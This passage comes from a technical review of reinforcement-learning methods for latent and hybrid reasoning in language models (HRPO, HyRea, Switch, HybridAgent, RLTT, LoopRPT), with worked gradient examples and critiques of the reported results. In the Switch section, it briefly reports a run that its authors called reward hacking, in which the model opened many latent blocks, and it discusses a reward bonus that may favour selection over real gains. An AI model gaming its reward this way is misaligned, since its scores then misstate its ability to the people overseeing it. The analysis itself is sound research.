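When the model reasons, it samples $u_1$, reads it as its next input, and continues until it has 64 thoughts, then writes the answer. It doesn't need the encoder or the invertible function for this. During reinforcement learning, the Gaussian terms give the thoughts the same kind of score-function credit that CoLaR gives its latent vectors. The normalizing flow matters mainly in the warm start, where it produces thoughts that a sequence of Gaussians can model well.

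A Gaussian has only one peak, so the distribution over a single thought can't represent a clean choice between two methods. But the mean of each thought depends on the previous thoughts, so small random differences early in the chain can lead to different methods later.

Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on Python problems with written solutions, then ran GRPO for 150 updates on 20,000 problems with unit tests as the reward. Average pass@1 over five coding benchmarks rose from 55.8% for the base model to 68.8% after supervised training and 70.1% after GRPO. All five benchmarks improved during GRPO, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Since the update credits the thoughts and the answer together, it's unclear from these gains how much the exact latent likelihood contributed. Comparison with a run that credited only the answer tokens would isolate its contribution.

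The model's outputs stayed varied after reinforcement learning. On two benchmarks, it scored higher than its supervised version at every number of attempts up to 128, while word-token GRPO matched or fell below its base model when given many attempts. However, training lasted only 150 updates, which left little time for variety to shrink.

A perturbation test suggests that changing the thoughts may do little to increase reward. Tu and colleagues added increasing Gaussian noise to sampled thoughts on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, until the noisy thoughts were almost unrelated to the originals (a cosine similarity of 0.12). Pass@1 fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%, although the programs often changed. They conclude that the thoughts affect which solution the model writes more than whether it is correct.

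In one of their examples, a three-term version of the Fibonacci sequence, different sampled thoughts led to different programs. One keeps three running variables, another builds a list, and another uses cached recursion. All 64 attempts passed the unit tests, so a training group of such rollouts would have no differences in reward, and training on those tests alone would not favor any of these strategies.

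## Hybrid schemes in which only sampled tokens have a likelihood

SLPO and NF-CoT give each continuous thought some form of density so that it can be trained with reward. Hybrid schemes don't need one because the model still samples ordinary tokens, and continuous vectors either accompany each token or fill short stretches between tokens. The update needs only the likelihood of the sampled tokens, which any language model already provides. The vectors can receive credit only through backpropagation, which some of these methods omit.

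### A gate that blends a mixture into each word

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced hybrid reasoning policy optimization, or HRPO. It trains ordinary instruction-tuned models and needs no example reasoning. At each reasoning step, the model samples a token $k_t$ from its probabilities $p_t$ as usual. A learned gate then blends a soft token $s_t$ into the sampled token's embedding:

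$$s_t = \sum_k \frac{p_t[k]}{\lVert p_t \rVert}\, e(k), \qquad \tilde e_{t+1} = a_t \odot e(k_t) + \sqrt{1 - a_t^2}\, \odot v_t \odot s_t,$$

$$a_t = \exp\big(-8\,\mathrm{softplus}(\Lambda) \odot u_t\big), \quad u_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_a e(k_t) + b_a\big), \quad v_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_x e(k_t) + b_x\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, $\Lambda$ is a learned vector, and $\mathrm{softplus}(\Lambda) = \log(1 + e^{\Lambda})$. When $a_t$ is 1, the next input is just the sampled word. The model's uncertainty affects only what goes into the mixture, because the gate depends only on which word was sampled. A word therefore gets the same weight whether the model sampled it with 99% or 40% confidence.

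Yue and colleagues initialize the gate close to ordinary reasoning by choosing $\Lambda$ so that $\exp(-8\,\mathrm{softplus}(\Lambda))$ lies between a minimum of 0.95, 0.98 or 0.99 and a maximum of 0.999. If the value is 0.98, $a_t$ is about 0.99, because $u_t$ and $v_t$ start near 0.5, and the mixture gets a weight of about $0.14 \times 0.5 = 0.07$. If tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the model samples A, the next input is roughly $1.05\,e(A) + 0.04\,e(B)$. The model can read such an input without a warm start. Once the reasoning ends, it writes the answer in ordinary text.

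The gradient is that of REINFORCE with standardised group advantages and a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}, s_{i,<t}\big)\right] - \beta\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The sampled words are the only random choices in the rollout, and each has a term in this sum. The mixtures need no term because the prompt, the words and the weights determine them. The gate is also deterministic, so reward can train it only by backpropagation from later words.

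The trainer stores the mixtures during the rollout, and the paper doesn't specify whether gradients also pass through them. Yue and colleagues use each rollout for only one update because the stored mixtures come from the old weights, and they consider reuse invalid even with a likelihood ratio. Reuse would be valid if the trainer recomputed the mixtures under the new weights, since the sampled tokens alone identify the rollout. But each mixture depends on the previous ones, so recomputing them would require a slow sequential pass.

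### What moves the gate

The weight on the mixture, $\sqrt{1-a_t^2}$, rose steadily in every run that Yue and colleagues plotted, even as the learning rate fell towards the end. The model may have earned more reward by relying on the continuous part, but the rise may also come from weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every update. Yue and colleagues chose a larger weight decay partly to push the gate towards the mixtures.

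A starting value of 0.98 corresponds to a $\Lambda$ of about $-6$, and weight decay moves $\Lambda$ towards 0, where the mixture dominates. With the listed weight decay of 0.1 and learning rate of 0.001 for $\Lambda$, 1,000 updates at the full rate would raise the mixture's weight from 0.14 to 0.19 without any reward. The rising curve is therefore poor evidence that the model learned to use its mixtures.

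The table shows average scores on five question-answering sets, where the model reads retrieved documents, and on five mathematics and science sets. The headline HRPO scores match the best result for each benchmark under any setting. The last column gives the lowest and highest averages over the gate's three starting ranges, with each range held fixed across the benchmarks.

| Model and tasks | PPO | GRPO | HRPO, headline | HRPO, fixed starting range |
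|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, question answering | 30.7 | 26.1 | 33.7 | 32.4–32.9 |
| Qwen 3B, question answering | 35.1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 37.4–37.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics and science | 60.0 | 60.7 | 61.7 | 60.8–61.4 |
| Qwen 3B, mathematics and science | 68.2 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 69.1–69.6 |

With a fixed starting range, HRPO scores 0 to 0.7 points higher than GRPO on mathematics and science. Its lead of more than six points on question answering with the 1.5B model mostly reflects a weak baseline, since GRPO scored only 0.7 points above the same model with retrieval and no training. PPO is a fairer comparison there, and HRPO beats it by about two points.

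Training curves on MATH are better evidence for keeping the sampled word. With its raw hidden states as input, the model produced nonsense and earned zero reward, so it had nothing to learn from. With only the soft tokens as input, its reward stayed close to HRPO's for a few hundred updates, then collapsed and recovered slowly. HRPO was about as stable as GRPO. It's less clear what the mixtures add after training, because Yue and colleagues don't report accuracy with the gate closed.

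### Replacing whole steps with hidden states

*Learning to Reason over Continuous Tokens with Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, introduces HyRea, a method in which the model alternates between words and hidden-state thoughts. Training starts with a supervised stage in which hidden-state thoughts replace the low-entropy steps of a written solution, where the model is most certain. GRPO then adjusts how the model reasons.

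According to a third-party summary, PaperNotes' *Learning to Reason over Continuous Tokens with Reinforcement Learning (HyRea)*, special marker tokens open and close each latent stretch, and both the supervised loss and the GRPO loss skip the latent positions. The model therefore gets score-function credit for its words and markers but not for its hidden states. The summary also lists three parts of the reward, for a correct answer, the right format and the use of latent mode.

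According to PaperNotes, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 83.6% on MATH-500 with HyRea, and its outputs average 387 tokens. A model trained with supervision and reinforcement learning to reason in words scores 84.2% and averages 698 tokens. Without reinforcement learning, HyRea scores only 71.8%. The gain from reinforcement learning doesn't show that the latent steps improved, because the reinforcement learning updates also train the words around them.

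Two of the ablations suggest that the latent steps contribute little. Replacing random steps instead of the most certain ones gives almost the same accuracy after training (83.4% against 83.6% on MATH-500). Raising the number of latent positions per replaced step from one to eight lowers accuracy from above 80% to below 10%. If the model were using the recurrence for longer calculations, more positions should help, at least up to a point.

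### Markers around a latent block

Switch, by Yang and colleagues, also places hidden-state thoughts between an entry marker and an exit marker. Its first supervised stage marks the stretches of a written solution where the model is least certain, the opposite of HyRea's choice. The second stage replaces the text between the markers with up to 16 latent positions per stretch, in all stretches at once. Replacing one stretch at a time worked worse, possibly because the model could rely on the remaining text and ignore the latent positions.

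Switch-GRPO then samples five rollouts per problem, running the real recurrence inside each latent block. The likelihood ratio includes terms for the words and markers but not for the latent positions. Suppose three of the five rollouts enter latent mode at the same point and two of them succeed, while the two that continue in words both fail. With rewards of 0 and 1, subtracting the group mean gives each successful rollout an advantage of 0.6 and each failed one $-0.4$. The entry marker's total credit across the three latent rollouts is $+0.8$, so it becomes more probable. But if the text before the block is the same, all three latent rollouts start with the same first thought, so the comparison favours latent mode over words without favouring one latent thought over another.

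### Credit for a thought that never varied

In principle, the thoughts can still receive credit through the later text. For example, suppose a model has a single latent thought consisting of one number, $z = w$, where $w$ is a weight. The model answers "102" to 17 × 6 with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-uz})$ and "96" otherwise, so $w$ determines the thought and $u$ determines how the thought affects the answer. With $w = -0.2$ and $u = 2$, the probability of "102" is 0.401.

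Two rollouts have exactly the same thought. One answers "102" and gets an advantage of $+1$, and the other answers "96" and gets $-1$. The derivatives of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the thought are

$$\frac{\partial \log P(102)}{\partial z} = u(1-p) = 1.20, \qquad \frac{\partial \log P(96)}{\partial z} = -up = -0.80.$$

Multiplying them by the advantages gives $+1.20$ and $+0.80$, which average to $+1.00$, so both rollouts push the thought upwards. Backpropagated credit doesn't cancel because, unlike the gradient of an invented likelihood, it depends on the answer that followed.

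An update with a step size of 0.1 moves $w$ to $-0.1$ and $u$ to 1.99, which raises the probability of "102" to 0.450. If the update treats the thought as fixed data, only $u$ changes, and the probability rises to 0.402.

Switch-GRPO is closer to the second calculation because it runs its latent positions without gradients. Reward can still change the thoughts, since the same network produces thoughts and words, but only as a side effect of training the network to write better text. Yang and colleagues also update three times on each batch of rollouts while replaying the recorded thoughts. After the first update, the model would no longer produce those thoughts, so the likelihood ratio is only approximate. HRPO avoids this problem by using each rollout once.

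### Reading the gain from 66.7% to 79.3%

Yang and colleagues trained Switch on Qwen3-8B. They report that after the supervised stages, Switch-GRPO raised accuracy from 66.7% to 79.3% on MATH-500 and from 80.2% to 89.2% on GSM8K. With only supervised training on written reasoning, the same base model scored 80.6% on MATH-500 and 88.6% on GSM8K. The comparison does not include a written-reasoning model trained with GRPO.

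Switch beats the best Coconut-style baseline, which scores 53.6% on MATH-500, by 25.7 points. But this compares a model that still reasons mostly in words, writing 1,721 visible tokens per problem, with models that write about 10. The developers explain on the model card, LARK-Lab's *SWITCH*, that they kept the visible text for verifiability, and they make no claim of token efficiency.

The 12.6-point gain could also come from selection. A second table presents the same two scores as accuracy on only the problems where the model chose latent mode, a share that fell from 81% to 58%. Out of every 100 problems, the model initially used latent mode on 81, getting 54 right and 27 wrong. If it stopped using latent mode on 15 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones, 58 would remain with 46 right, or 79.3%. Latent-mode accuracy would then rise by the full 12.6 points even if the model solved no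 new problems.

The reward may encourage this kind of selection. In the main text, Yang and colleagues describe a bonus of 1 for correct answers that use latent mode. The formula in their appendix also subtracts 1 for wrong answers that use it. Under that formula, if a latent attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the expected bonus is $2s - 1$, which is positive only on problems that the model solves more than half the time. Under either version, the supervised stages taught the model to use latent mode and a separate term rewarded it for doing so, so the latent use didn't come from rewarding correctness alone.

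The gain looks even smaller in the detailed log, because the 79.3% comes from a different, stronger run. The table shows results from the logged run, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy, all problems | Problems using latent mode | Accuracy with latent mode | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 81 | 66.7 | 84 |
| 200 updates | 78.0 | 67 | 74.6 | 85 |
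| 600 updates | 75.0 | 62 | 66.1 | 90 |
| 800 updates | 72.6 | 58 | 67.8 | 79 |

Yang and colleagues analyse the checkpoint at 800 updates, where accuracy in latent mode is only 1.1 points above its starting value and overall accuracy is 2.6 points above. The checkpoint at 200 updates is much better. Length explains some of the later decline, because 18.4% of answers at 800 updates ran into the token limit. The lower accuracy in latent mode doesn't prove that latent mode does harm, since the model may use it for harder problems.

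After about 1,200 updates, the model used latent mode on every problem and opened about 13 latent blocks per problem, up from about one. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it looks more like instability, because the average reward was falling at the time and the bonus for using latent mode is the same regardless of how many blocks the model opens.

### Do the latent thoughts matter?

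Yang and colleagues tested whether the model uses its thoughts by changing them during generation. They looked mainly at problems the model had answered correctly in latent mode, so normal accuracy on this subset is 100% by construction. Accuracy fell to 33.3% when they replaced the hidden states with zeros, 81.0% when they skipped the latent steps, and 90.5% when they used random vectors of the same length as the originals.

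They conclude that the latent steps perform computation specific to the problem. The result for random vectors suggests otherwise, since the model still answered nine in ten correctly with vectors that contain nothing about the problem. Zero vectors probably lowered accuracy so much because they are unlike any input the network has seen. The subset also exaggerates every loss, since its accuracy can only fall. Over all the problems tested, random vectors gave 72% and skipping gave 70%, close to the model's normal 72.6%. The subset may also have been tiny. The subset's three percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 21, in which case random vectors and skipping differ by two answers.

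To find where the latent computation happens, Yang and colleagues also converted each hidden state into next-token probabilities. The exit marker had a probability of at least 0.99 at every latent step. Only the first step had next most likely tokens that related to the problem, such as "inverse", "arc" and "angle" in a trigonometry question. The model would exit after one latent step if the software didn't force it to run four. Yang and colleagues infer that the useful computation happens in a single hidden-state transition, on entry to the latent phase.

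If so, a single step should be enough, but accuracy was only 53.0% without the four-step minimum. That figure comes from a later stage of the supervised curriculum than the 70.0% measured with the minimum in place, so the two aren't directly comparable. The later steps may contribute something, or the model may simply need the format it saw in training. Either way, there is little sign of a long calculation in latent space, which is consistent with HyRea's failure when it had more latent positions.

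### Thoughts that are nearly words

Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, trained a hybrid model whose latent thoughts clearly do matter. Their HybridAgent can run Python code and search the web, which requires text, and it reasons partly in latent mode between those actions. A small added network converts each hidden state into the next input:

$$\tilde e_{t+1} = h_t + W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 h_t),$$

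where GELU is a standard non-linear function. Supervised training fits this output to the embedding of the word that the written solution had at that position. The model samples a marker to enter latent mode, but it leaves automatically when the exit marker's embedding is the nearest one to its current thought. Entry therefore has a likelihood and exit has none.

During reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues freeze the added network, replay the recorded thoughts unchanged and compute likelihoods only for sampled text. They correctly prove that the probability of a rollout is the product of its text probabilities, but the gradient of that product should also include the weights' effect on the thoughts, which the replay omits. Freezing the added network doesn't keep the thoughts constant, because the main network that supplies the hidden states keeps changing. The replay preserves more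 credit than Switch-GRPO, since gradients can reach the layers that process a recorded thought, though not the step that produced it.

The reward covers correctness, format and the use of both tools, but includes no bonus for latent mode. The latent share of the 14-billion-parameter model's output still rose during training. This is the best evidence so far that such a reward can increase the use of latent mode. But the share is measured in steps, so it would also rise if the latent blocks got longer, and the model doesn't sample their length.

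On MATH-500, HybridAgent reaches 84.6% with 8 billion parameters and 88.2% with 14 billion, compared with 82.0% and 87.4% for word-token GRPO. The standard deviation across runs averages about three points on the mathematics sets, so these leads are within the noise. The lead is much larger on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require tools, where the 8B model scores 43.7% and GRPO 32.0%. But HybridAgent scores 35.9% there even when the reward ignores whether the answer is correct, so 3.9 points of its lead can't come from better latent reasoning learned from outcome reward.

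The next table shows how MATH-500 accuracy responds to changes in the latent thoughts.

| Change during generation | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Each thought replaced by the nearest word embedding | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| Latent mode blocked | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| Thoughts shuffled within each block | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| One latent step per block | 72.2 | 75.0 |
| Every thought replaced by the average thought | 53.6 | 58.4 |
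| Thoughts taken from another problem | 44.8 | 48.6 |

Unlike Switch, HybridAgent depends on the content and order of its thoughts and on having several of them. But replacing each thought with the nearest word embedding lowers the score by only one or two points. The thoughts behave like words that the model reads without sampling, as expected from their supervised training. A latent block in HybridAgent is therefore close to greedily decoded text, and any strategy it carries out could probably be written down.

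### Exploration through words and mode switches

Latent thoughts vary across hybrid rollouts because the sampled words before a latent block vary. If one rollout writes "use 20" before entering latent mode and another writes "use 10", their hidden states differ from then on. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the update makes "20" more likely, along with the thoughts that follow it. Training can therefore reinforce latent computations without a density for any of them, provided that some sampled word or marker leads to them.

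Neither Switch nor HybridAgent uses dropout or other noise to vary the latent thoughts, so training can't compare different thoughts that follow the same words. If the model writes "use 20" and its latent block then computes 20 × 6 correctly but subtracts the wrong number, every rollout with that text makes the same mistake. Full backpropagation could gradually correct the block, as in the worked example, if small changes to it make "102" more likely. When the gradient is cut, the block can be corrected only through updates to the weights it shares with text, though the model can also learn to avoid the block by writing out the subtraction in words.

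## Outcome reward in looped models

A looped model samples each token after several passes through the same layers, so ordinary GRPO can compute a valid likelihood for every token the model generates. The passes are deterministic, so the reward can influence them only through backpropagation, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough.

### What ordinary GRPO leaves out

Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, argue that GRPO assigns credit only to the last latent state. Only that state receives credit directly, but the gradient also flows back through the earlier passes. Suppose the latent state is one number that starts at 1, each of four passes multiplies it by a weight $w$, and the result is the logit of "102". The logit is $w^4$ and its derivative is $4w^3$, to which each pass contributes $w^3$. At $w = 0.9$, each pass contributes 0.729.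 In a real network the contributions differ, and some may fade as the gradient travels back. But the passes share their weights, so even a gradient that reached only the last pass would change the earlier ones.

With full backpropagation, and without clipping, standardisation or division by response length, the average GRPO gradient also equals the gradient of expected reward, apart from a constant factor. It doesn't compare different latent computations for the same text, because the model produces only one. It also leaves out the predictions the model would have made if it had stopped earlier, which is not a mistake when every token gets all four passes, because those predictions don't affect the reward.

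### Ouro's own attempt

Zhu and colleagues tried GRPO and a related method, DAPO, after supervised training on about 8.3 million examples. Neither significantly improved on the supervised models.

They attribute the problem mainly to the exit gate. Fast generation software is designed for every token to take the same route through the network, but Ouro can stop after a different number of passes for each token. In their first workaround, they generated text with all four passes, found the pass at which the gate would have stopped, and computed the loss only up to that pass. The tokens were therefore sampled from one distribution, but the update used their likelihood under another.

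In their second attempt, Zhu and colleagues used four passes for both generation and training, which removed the mismatch. Training ran normally, but the resulting models still didn't beat the supervised ones, so the gate can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that small models with so much supervised training had little left to gain.

Later results make it unlikely that looping itself was the obstacle. In *ScaleRLT*, Lu, Ni and Li (2026) ran GRPO on Ouro-1.4B with all four passes, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34% to 90% in 100 updates. The reward clearly had an effect, but Zhu and colleagues had measured 78.9% for the base model under a different protocol, so much of the gain probably came from eliciting an ability the model already had.

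Lu and colleagues also trained a version that produces most tokens after two passes and every fourth token after all four. The update uses each token's likelihood from the pass that produced it, and accuracy rose from 23% to 82%. Reinforcement learning can therefore work with varying depth if each token's likelihood is computed at the depth used in the rollout. But the depths followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment doesn't test a learned gate.

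### RLTT's credit for every pass

RLTT, short for Reward Latent Thought Trajectories, is Williams and Tureci's alternative to GRPO. It reads a token distribution after every pass, using the output matrix $W$ that normally reads only the last one:

$$P^{(t)}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W h_j^{(t)}\big), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

The early distributions are meaningful in Ouro because its pretraining already taught every pass to predict the next token. During rollouts, the model still samples from the last distribution. The update then replaces the usual log-probability with a weighted sum over passes:

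$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{j}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t\,\nabla\log P^{(t)}\big(y_{i,j}\mid x, y_{i,<j}\big)\right], \qquad \sum_t \omega_t = 1.$$

A separate penalty for drifting from the starting model applies only to the last pass. The weights $\omega_t$ can be equal, rise with $t$, or follow the exit gate's probabilities, as they do in the main experiments.

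Suppose the model samples "102" and the rollout has an advantage of 1. The four passes give that token probabilities $p_t$ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The weights $\omega_t$ are 0.25 each if equal, or 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 if they rise linearly. The direct credit to the token's logit at pass $t$ is $\omega_t(1 - p_t)$.

| Pass | Probability of "102" | GRPO | RLTT, equal weights | RLTT, rising weights |
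|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The weighted log-likelihood is $-1.26$ with equal weights and $-0.92$ with rising weights, compared with $-0.22$ for the last pass alone. With equal weights, the first pass gets 4.5 times as much direct credit as the last because it was the least confident. With rising weights, the second and third passes still get more direct credit than the fourth.

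Only the last row is part of the policy gradient. With fixed weights, RLTT's update is $\omega_T$ times the ordinary gradient plus an extra term for predictions that never influenced the rollout. This term doesn't average to zero. If every draw had an advantage of 1, the average credit to "102" at the first pass would be $\omega_1(0.8 - 0.1)$, or 0.175 with equal weights. Successful rollouts therefore train the early passes to match the last one, and failed rollouts push them away from it. As with one-sided noise in Latent-GRPO, these effects cancel only partly once the rollouts diverge.

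If the exit gate's probabilities are used as weights and gradients can change them, training may also shift probability away from the last pass. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes an RLTT run in which the probability of exiting at the last pass fell from 0.29 to about 0.03 within 106 updates. The loss allows this because lowering the weighted log-likelihood improves the objective when the advantage is $-1$. In the example above, moving 0.01 of weight from the fourth pass to the first lowers it by 0.021. Successful rollouts push the other way, so the collapse also requires failed rollouts to have the stronger effect. In a second run that blocked gradients through the weights, the probability of exiting at the last pass stayed between 0.28 and 0.31 for all 140 updates.

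### Accuracy under a token limit

Williams and Tureci trained the Thinking versions of Ouro on MATH for 140 updates, with 32 problems per update, eight rollouts per problem and at most 2,048 tokens per rollout. The GRPO baseline had the same settings. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding. BeyondAIME is a set of harder competition problems.

| Benchmark | 1.4B untrained | 1.4B GRPO | 1.4B RLTT | 2.6B untrained | 2.6B GRPO | 2.6B RLTT |
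|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.2 | 77.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GSM8K | 90.7 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| GPQA | 12.1 | 14.7 | 26.8 | 18.7 | 19.7 | 38.4 |

RLTT clearly beats GRPO on everything except GSM8K. But the models could write at most 3,072 tokens on the competition sets and 2,048 on GPQA. Zhu and colleagues reported 64.7% on AIME 2024 and 52.7% on GPQA for the same 2.6B model before any reinforcement learning. The untrained scores in the table are probably so much lower because most answers hit the token limit. RLTT recovers part of that loss by teaching the model to finish sooner. Its scores don't show that the trained model can solve problems the untrained model couldn't solve with more tokens.

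Results at different token limits support this reading. On MATH-500, the 2.6B model scores 78.4% with RLTT and 42.4% with GRPO when limited to 1,024 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, the scores are 89.8% and 80.8%. RLTT's lead falls from 36 points at 1,024 tokens to 8.4 at 3,072, but is 9 at 4,096, so it may not disappear at higher limits.

It is less clear why RLTT shortens the responses more than GRPO does. Williams and Tureci say the reward gives no incentive for brevity, but under both methods an attempt that hits the 2,048-token limit before answering earns nothing. Their proof that RLTT should favour shorter responses assumes that training subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at every token and that this penalty is larger under RLTT, but neither objective contains such a penalty.

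A simpler possibility is that RLTT learns faster. In the worked example, its direct credit with equal weights totals 0.625, compared with 0.20 for GRPO. The optimiser and gradient clipping reduce the effect of this difference in size, but a GRPO run with more updates or a higher learning rate would be a useful control.

Williams and Tureci also report that RLTT's gradients have a better signal-to-noise ratio than GRPO's on AIME 2024 and BeyondAIME, and a worse one on GSM8K. But they say they measured the gradient at the last pass's logits, where RLTT's gradient is just GRPO's multiplied by $\omega_T$, so the two methods' ratios should hardly differ for the same model and rollouts.

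### Fewer passes and more memory

If crediting early passes improves them, RLTT should help most when the model stops early. The 2.6B model gave these results on MATH-500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

| Training | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.4 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 71.6 |
| RLTT | 37.4 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 86.0 |

RLTT with two passes beats GRPO with four. However, dropping from four passes to two lowers RLTT's score by 4.8 points and GRPO's by 5.4, so RLTT's advantage is nearly the same at either depth. A general improvement, or shorter answers at every depth, would explain these results just as well as better early passes would. On GSM8K, RLTT leads by about 30 points at two or more passes, but this is mainly because the test cut responses off at 512 tokens. With 3,072 tokens, GRPO scores 93.9%.

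*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) independently tested an Ouro model trained with RLTT, sampling two answers per question and counting a question as solved if either was right. The model solved 38% of the questions with one pass, 84% with two, 86% with three and 80% with four. These percentages are consistent with a held-out set of 50 questions, so the drop at the fourth pass would be only three questions. The ordinary 2.6B Thinking model solved 18% with one pass and 70% with four.

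RLTT's main practical drawback is its memory use, because training has to keep log-probabilities for every pass. Williams and Tureci had to halve the number of tokens each processor handled at once, to 8,192, and make up the difference with more, smaller steps. Training was still faster than with GRPO, taking 49 hours instead of 54, because the responses were shorter.

### LoopRPT and the learned exit

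*LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also assigns credit pass by pass, but its model reads written solutions to competition problems instead of attempting the problems itself. (This is a different team from the one behind Multiplex Thinking.) The reward depends on how well each pass predicts the next token of the solution, not on a final answer. LoopRPT is therefore a form of continued pretraining.

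The method concentrates on hard tokens. A teacher, which is a slowly updated average of the model's own weights, predicts every token, and training keeps the 20% in each solution where the teacher's last-pass distribution has the highest entropy. The reward for stopping at pass $k$ is

$$R(k) = \log P^{(k)}(x_j \mid x_{<j}) - b - \lambda\,(k - k_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x_j$ is the true next token, $k_{\text{ref}}$ is the pass at which the teacher would stop, and $b$ is the log-probability the teacher assigns to the true token at that pass. The penalty per pass, $\lambda$, ranges from 0.02 for the most uncertain tokens to 0.03 for the easiest.

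Suppose the student assigns the true token probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 over its four passes, the teacher assigns that token 0.5 at the third pass, and $\lambda = 0.025$. The rewards are $-1.56$, $-0.89$, $-0.22$ and $+0.45$, so the fourth pass is worth taking despite the penalty. If the last two probabilities were 0.80 and 0.81, the fourth pass would raise the log-probability by only 0.012 and add a penalty of 0.025, so stopping at the third would be better.

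To train the exit gate, LoopRPT runs the passes eight times for each hard token, adding Gaussian noise to the hidden states. Each run gives slightly different exit probabilities, and LoopRPT samples a stopping point from them. The update makes stopping points with above-average rewards more likely. LoopRPT thus assigns score-function credit to the number of passes, much as SLPO does to the number of thoughts through its stopping head.

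The noise doesn't assign credit to the latent computation itself. Training rewards come from a separate run without noise, so two noisy runs that stop at the same pass get the same reward even if their hidden states are very different. Removing the noise lowers accuracy on hard tokens by only 0.06 points and raises the average number of passes from 3.07 to 3.29.

The layers learn mostly from a supervised loss that raises the true token's probability at every pass. Passes with higher exit probabilities and rewards get more weight, but the differences are small. If the exit probabilities in the example were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the four weights would be 0.18, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.33, so the pass with the worst reward would still get more than half the weight of the pass with the best.

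The teacher has less influence than the formula suggests. For a given token, $b$ and $\lambda k_{\text{ref}}$ are the same at every pass, so they cancel when LoopRPT subtracts the average reward, both in the gate's update and in the weights for the supervised loss. Tang and colleagues found that training without the teacher led to premature exits and a collapse in accuracy, but that experiment also removed a penalty for drifting from the teacher. If the code follows the published equations, the missing baseline can't explain the collapse.

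LoopRPT reduces computation. For hard tokens in the 2.6B model, the average number of passes fell from 3.51 to 2.28, while next-token accuracy rose from 34.4% to 37.2%. GSM8K accuracy rose from 81.8% to 85.4%, compared with 82.4% after ordinary next-token training on the same data. When the model had to answer GSM8K questions without written reasoning, its score rose from 41.3% to 67.3%. This last gain is not clear evidence of better latent computation, because there is no result for ordinary next-token training on that test, and some of the gain could come from learning the answer format.

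Tang and colleagues also ran GRPO as a control, and the 1.4B model's GSM8K score fell from 78.2% to 4.2%. They attribute the drop to sparse rewards failing to assign credit to the passes. But Lu and colleagues reached 90% with GRPO on an Ouro model of the same size, so a problem with Tang and colleagues' run is a more likely explanation.

None of these methods samples the exit pass and rewards it for a correct final answer, though doing so would be straightforward in principle. The log-likelihood of each step would be $\log \pi(t) + \log P^{(t)}(y_j)$, where $\pi(t)$ is the gate's probability of stopping at pass $t$. The reward could then train the choice of both token and depth.

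### The cost of readable early passes

RLTT and LoopRPT both favour computations whose answer is readable early. Suppose there are two ways to compute 17 × 6 in four passes. The first gives "102" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, as before. The second uses its first three passes for intermediate results, so the output matrix gives "102" a probability of 0.01 after each of them, and 0.9 after the fourth.

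The second computation is right more often, and GRPO would favour it. RLTT's weighted log-likelihood for "102" is $-1.26$ for the first and $-3.48$ for the second with equal weights, or $-0.92$ and $-2.81$ with rising weights. When the second computation succeeds, about 97% of the direct credit under equal weights goes towards making its early passes predict "102". This could damage the better computation if the hidden state doesn't have room for both the intermediate results and an early guess. RLTT would also train a computation that first favours "96" and corrects itself in the last pass to predict "102" earlier.

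Williams and Tureci also checked whether early states collapse onto the final one, in which case later passes would add nothing. On 30 competition problems, they compared the hidden state after each pass with the state after the fourth, using a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment. With RLTT, similarity rises with each pass, from 0.849 to 0.869 to 0.978. With GRPO, it falls from 0.836 to 0.788, then rises to 0.974. They conclude that RLTT makes refinement steadier without making the later passes redundant.

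The same numbers could also reflect a drawback of RLTT. GRPO's second pass moves away from the final state, as it would if the computation needed an intermediate result very different from the answer, and RLTT removes this movement. The measure is also unreliable because, with so few problems, even unrelated random vectors with as many coordinates as Ouro's hidden states would score close to 1.

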